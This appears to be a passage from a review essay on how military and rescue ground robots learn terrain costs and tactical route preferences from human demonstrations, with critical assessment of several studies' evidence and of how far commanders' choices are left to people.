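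They first tried the method on overhead images. On a two-square-kilometer site, a specialist took 40 minutes to sort the ground into categories and 20 more to set their costs, while drawing example paths took 12 minutes. The researchers measured how far the planner's paths differed from example paths not used in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.56 with the hand-set costs, 0.52 with costs learned from the specialist's categories, and 0.43 with costs learned from the full image data. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from skipping the categories, which left out useful distinctions between kinds of ground.

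Crusher later drove more than 600 kilometers using learned overhead maps in tests that its sponsor monitored. The researchers also ran it on two courses with each kind of map. With the learned map, Crusher drove 2 to 3 percent farther, but its onboard sensing system assigned the ground it crossed a total penalty 15 to 23 percent lower. That system still used penalties set by hand, so the lower total did not simply reflect the values in the learned map.

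For the onboard sensors, the researchers compared four sets of costs over more than 150 kilometers of driving, with 295 short trials for each set. Crusher's long-range planner ignored the vehicle's turning limits, and its short-range planner considered only a small set of possible movements.

| How the team set the costs | Average commanded speed | Safety stops per trial |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3.24 m/s | 0.027 |
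| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.054 |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.034 |
| Same, after matching the drives to movements the planner could make | 3.39 m/s | 0.030 |

The second set of costs led to about 16 emergency stops, compared with about 8 for the hand-set costs. The long-range planner could swerve freely, so it needed only slightly higher costs for obstacles to reproduce the expert's path. These costs were too low to make the actual vehicle turn away in time. The expert's driving had not changed, so the worse performance came entirely from how the recorded driving was converted into vehicle behavior.

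The last set of costs worked about as safely as the hand-set ones, and slightly faster. Its main benefit was saving engineers' time, though that benefit is somewhat overstated because the program learned from sensor features that engineers had spent years developing.

Silver and colleagues also improved the results slightly by discarding the moments in a drive that even a very flexible cost function could not explain, about 10 percent of the total. Most of these were probably mistakes or maneuvers the planner couldn't copy, but in some the driver might have been responding to something the sensors missed. The researchers recognize this and suggest that a specialist look through the discarded moments for missing capabilities. A study of tacit knowledge should probably start with those moments.

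Crusher learned what ground to cross, but no trial tested whether its routes suited a mission. Its demonstrators were the vehicle's safety operators, whose job was to keep it from harm. An earlier planner in the same line of research learned something closer to tactics. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes how training on "stealthy" example paths taught that planner to favor dense vegetation, though this does not show that the vegetation would have hidden a vehicle.

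### Army robots and a handful of demonstrations

The Army Research Laboratory wanted soldiers and relief workers to be able to teach a robot a new behavior on the spot. In *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2022) used a small wheeled robot that mapped obstacles with a laser scanner and labeled road and grass in its camera images. It also made blurred copies of each map to gauge how close a piece of road was to grass or a wall.

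The robot learned a weight for each of these features, using the choice formula from reward learning theory with every possible path as an option. During training, each weight moves in this direction:

change in weight ∝ amount of the feature on the demonstrated paths − amount expected on the learner's own paths

If the demonstrated paths contain 50 squares of road beside grass and the learner's paths would contain 20 on average, the weight for being near grass rises.

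The first behavior was to drive along the edge of the road, out of the way of larger vehicles. The robot learned it from six demonstrations at a wooded crossroads, and the researchers tested it in a mock village with gravel and dirt roads. At eight of nine sites, the robot's path was closer on average to a human driver's path than an ordinary planner's was. The ordinary planner ignored terrain, however, which made it a weak baseline. The satellite positioning was also sometimes off by two or three meters, more than the difference between the planners at most sites.

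At the ninth site the road was narrow, with little grass beside it, and in one run the robot left the road. It had learned to stay near grass, but the person wanted it to stay out of traffic. At the crossroads, staying near grass had also kept it out of traffic, an overlap that is common when a system imitates the right action for the wrong reason.

The second behavior was covert movement, which the researchers define as staying close to buildings and out of open areas. They recorded four demonstrations, retrained the robot and tested it within the last few hours of their fieldwork. At the one site they tried, the robot's paths were on average 1.4 meters from the person's path, compared with 5.2 meters for the ordinary planner.

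This is tactical behavior in Ingurgio and colleagues' sense, and teaching it took very little time. But the researchers had already put the behavior into words, and the demonstrations only set the weights. They describe the driver only as a human and don't mention tactical experience. They also checked the result by comparing paths, so they did not find out whether an observer could see the robot. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a simple tactical rule quickly from demonstrations, but not that the demonstrations captured any of an experienced scout's tacit knowledge.

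For a third behavior, the researchers marked circles on the map to represent suspected explosives. The robot was to avoid these circles and otherwise keep to the edge of the road. A person had supplied the locations, so the robot did not have to recognize the danger, and recognizing danger is much of a commander's skill.

Conflicting aims are harder to demonstrate. Route Fifty's *Robots learn by 'following the leader'* (2018) reports a case in which the laboratory's robot also had to avoid a sniper's field of view. John Rogers, one of the researchers, said that the robot "needs to break one of the behaviors". If a soldier demonstrates each behavior separately, the recordings don't show which one to break. The soldier would have to drive in places where the two conflict, or answer questions about them.

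The U.S. Army's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020) describes a later project with the University of Texas at Austin, in which an algorithm used demonstrations of human driving to improve existing navigation software. The researchers tried it on an experimental Army vehicle. A soldier could provide this kind of training with a game controller, but it improves driving more than tactics.

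### What a disaster changes

Wigness and colleagues also considered disaster relief. After a hurricane, mud or sand may cover a road, and a robot that relies on what it learned beforehand could be in danger. Their later experiments therefore use the same features for every behavior, so the robot can switch behaviors by loading different weights. A person can also interrupt the robot, drive a better path and have it retrain from its current weights.

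New weights can't correct a wrong label, though. If the camera software labels a mud-covered road as ordinary road, a demonstration that avoids the mud will train the robot to avoid roads. Someone would first have to train the software to recognize mud, and the laboratory has worked separately on ways to do that with fewer labeled images.

A cost map also limits what a rescue robot can learn, because it encodes where to go but not when to stop. A planner that compares path costs cannot represent the fire commander's pause to listen for survivors. The same problem would arise in emergency driving, where a driver may slow at a junction to see whether other traffic has noticed the siren.

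None of these trials took place at a fire, in a collapsed building or in an ambulance on a call. They give rescue teams a way to retrain a robot quickly, but little evidence about which parts of a rescuer's judgment the robot would learn.

### What newer off-road vehicles learn from

More recent research relies heavily on simulation and unlabeled data. *TADPO* (2026) trains a driving system entirely in simulation, where it first learns from a teacher's actions and then explores beyond them. The system then drove a full-scale off-road vehicle at speed, using camera images, without further training. *TravSUITE* (2026) estimates which ground a vehicle can cross using self-supervised inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from recorded driving.

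Both concern driving, which suits a simulator because it can show when a vehicle tips over or gets stuck and let it try again thousands of times. A simulator can show whether a sergeant would have accepted the route only if somebody has already programmed or recorded her judgment. The teacher in this kind of training also doesn't have to be a person.

A vehicle and its operator may then assess the same ground differently. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey research on remotely operated robots in *Tele-Traversability* and argue that engineers should measure this difference as well as the robot's physical ability. The robot uses its sensors on site, while the operator relies on delayed and incomplete video. Experienced operators tend to predict better how the robot will handle the ground, while novices are often more cautious. A system trained on takeovers could therefore learn a novice's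 caution as if it were expertise.

One measure that they propose compares the points at which the two change their minds:

alignment = 1 − |human threshold − robot threshold| ÷ range

The result can't go below 0. If the sergeant refuses slopes steeper than 20 degrees, the vehicle refuses those steeper than 26, and the range that matters is 12 degrees wide, the alignment is 0.5. Simple agreement would hide this difference in an area with mostly gentle slopes. Feng and colleagues describe their measures as preliminary. This measure also assumes a single threshold, but the sergeant's slope limit probably depends on how wet the ground is.

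### Planners that use doctrine or invented rules

Some newer systems address tactical decisions directly. *ARGUS* (Soares and Grilo, 2025) presents a route planner for military ground vehicles that weighs travel time against the risk of detection. A commander can ask for a balance between the two, the fastest route below a risk limit, or the safest route within a time limit. The planner combines this choice with terrain maps and estimates of where threats might be.

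The commander's preference is therefore an input for each mission, so the planner does not need to learn it. A time limit is also much easier to state than the balance setting, which requires commanders to express their trade-off as a number between 0 and 1. The planner also relies on estimates of where threats might be, which come from terrain analysis and doctrinal rules of thumb, and on a detection formula from radar theory. The method does not include interviewing or observing experienced operators.

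Soares and Grilo tested the planner on a map of a Portuguese training area of about 30 square kilometers. When they raised the time limit from 30 to 40 minutes, it found a longer route and its estimate of the vehicle's chance of survival rose from 2 to 12 percent. These percentages are doubtful. The paper's formula gives the chance of survival as exp(−total risk). The safest route has a total risk of 20.28, which would make the chance less than two in a billion, but the paper reports 36 percent. That figure and several others fit only if the total risk is first divided by 20, a step the formulas don't include. Dividing by 20 would not change which route is safest, but a commander might take the percentage literally.

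In a Portuguese Army exercise, the researchers exported a route from the planner and loaded it into a real robot's control software, which confirmed that the file worked. To check the judgment behind the route, they could have given experienced soldiers the same map and threat estimates, asked each to draw a route, and compared the results with the planner's. Crusher's developers had done much the same with paths drawn by a team member who had not worked on the terrain costs derived from overhead data.

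A system for commanding several vehicles has even less connection to real operators, though it is designed to imitate one. Wang, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, use one model to describe an overhead image of a simulated confrontation and a small language model to instruct each vehicle. They trained both on labels from what they call an expert system, a set of 11 rules that link conditions such as distance and line of sight to actions.

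Wang and colleagues describe these rules as consistent with expert reasoning, but they don't name any expert, interview or manual as the source. They tested the system by its win rate, which was 83 percent against a rule-based opponent and 80 percent against one trained by reinforcement learning. The simulation is noisy, since the rule-based side won 58 percent of the time against itself, when it should have won about half. The result still suggests that the system plays this game better than the alternatives. But winning in a 30-by-16-meter arena with a complete view from above is weak evidence about a commander who has to work out where everyone is.

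The language model also generates explanations for its decisions. These can read like a commander's reasoning, so an engineer could mistake them for elicited judgment. The model learned them from the researchers' rules, which officers had no chance to dispute.

### A choice to leave with the commander

Engineers may not need to learn every tactical preference. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery but aircraft can't get through, so the commander sends the casualty in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast but exposed, one partly covered but possibly blocked, and one well hidden but slow and steep.

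The commander picks the second route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report back if its exposure rises above normal limits, and send the commander a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. On the way, it slows down because it is raising dust, which adds only 2 to 3 percent. Then it reaches a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7 percent. Its message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves it later.

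In this arrangement, the vehicle needs information about ground and exposure, but not about how much the commander values a minute of the casualty's time. One good reason to leave that choice to a person is that it depends on information the vehicle may not have, such as what the rest of the unit is about to do. The fast route, for instance, could draw fire onto other soldiers. Leaving the choice to a person also makes clear who is responsible for it, and avoids the difficulty in the triage studies of deciding whose priorities every vehicle should share.

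Hepworth and colleagues also emphasize that a vehicle that has its orders can carry on if an enemy jams its radio link, whereas continuous human control requires a constant link. They base this on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how.

But the commander has to choose mid-battle, perhaps for several vehicles at once. A learned preference would be quicker, and might reflect calmer judgment if researchers had elicited it beforehand. And if the vehicle underestimates the danger on the second route, or never offers a fourth, even a sensible commander will choose badly. Researchers therefore still need to elicit what experienced operators know about the ground, even when a person makes the final choice.

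In the case of the fallen tree, the vehicle was ordered to notify the commander of a long detour, but not told whether it had to wait for an answer. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a departure from the approved limits, justified by the commander's overall intent. A driver who had served with this commander would probably know what "notify me" meant, through tacit knowledge of the unspoken kind, but the vehicle has only the wording of the order. Before a mission, engineers could describe the blocked track and the dead radio to commanders and ask each of them what the vehicle should do.
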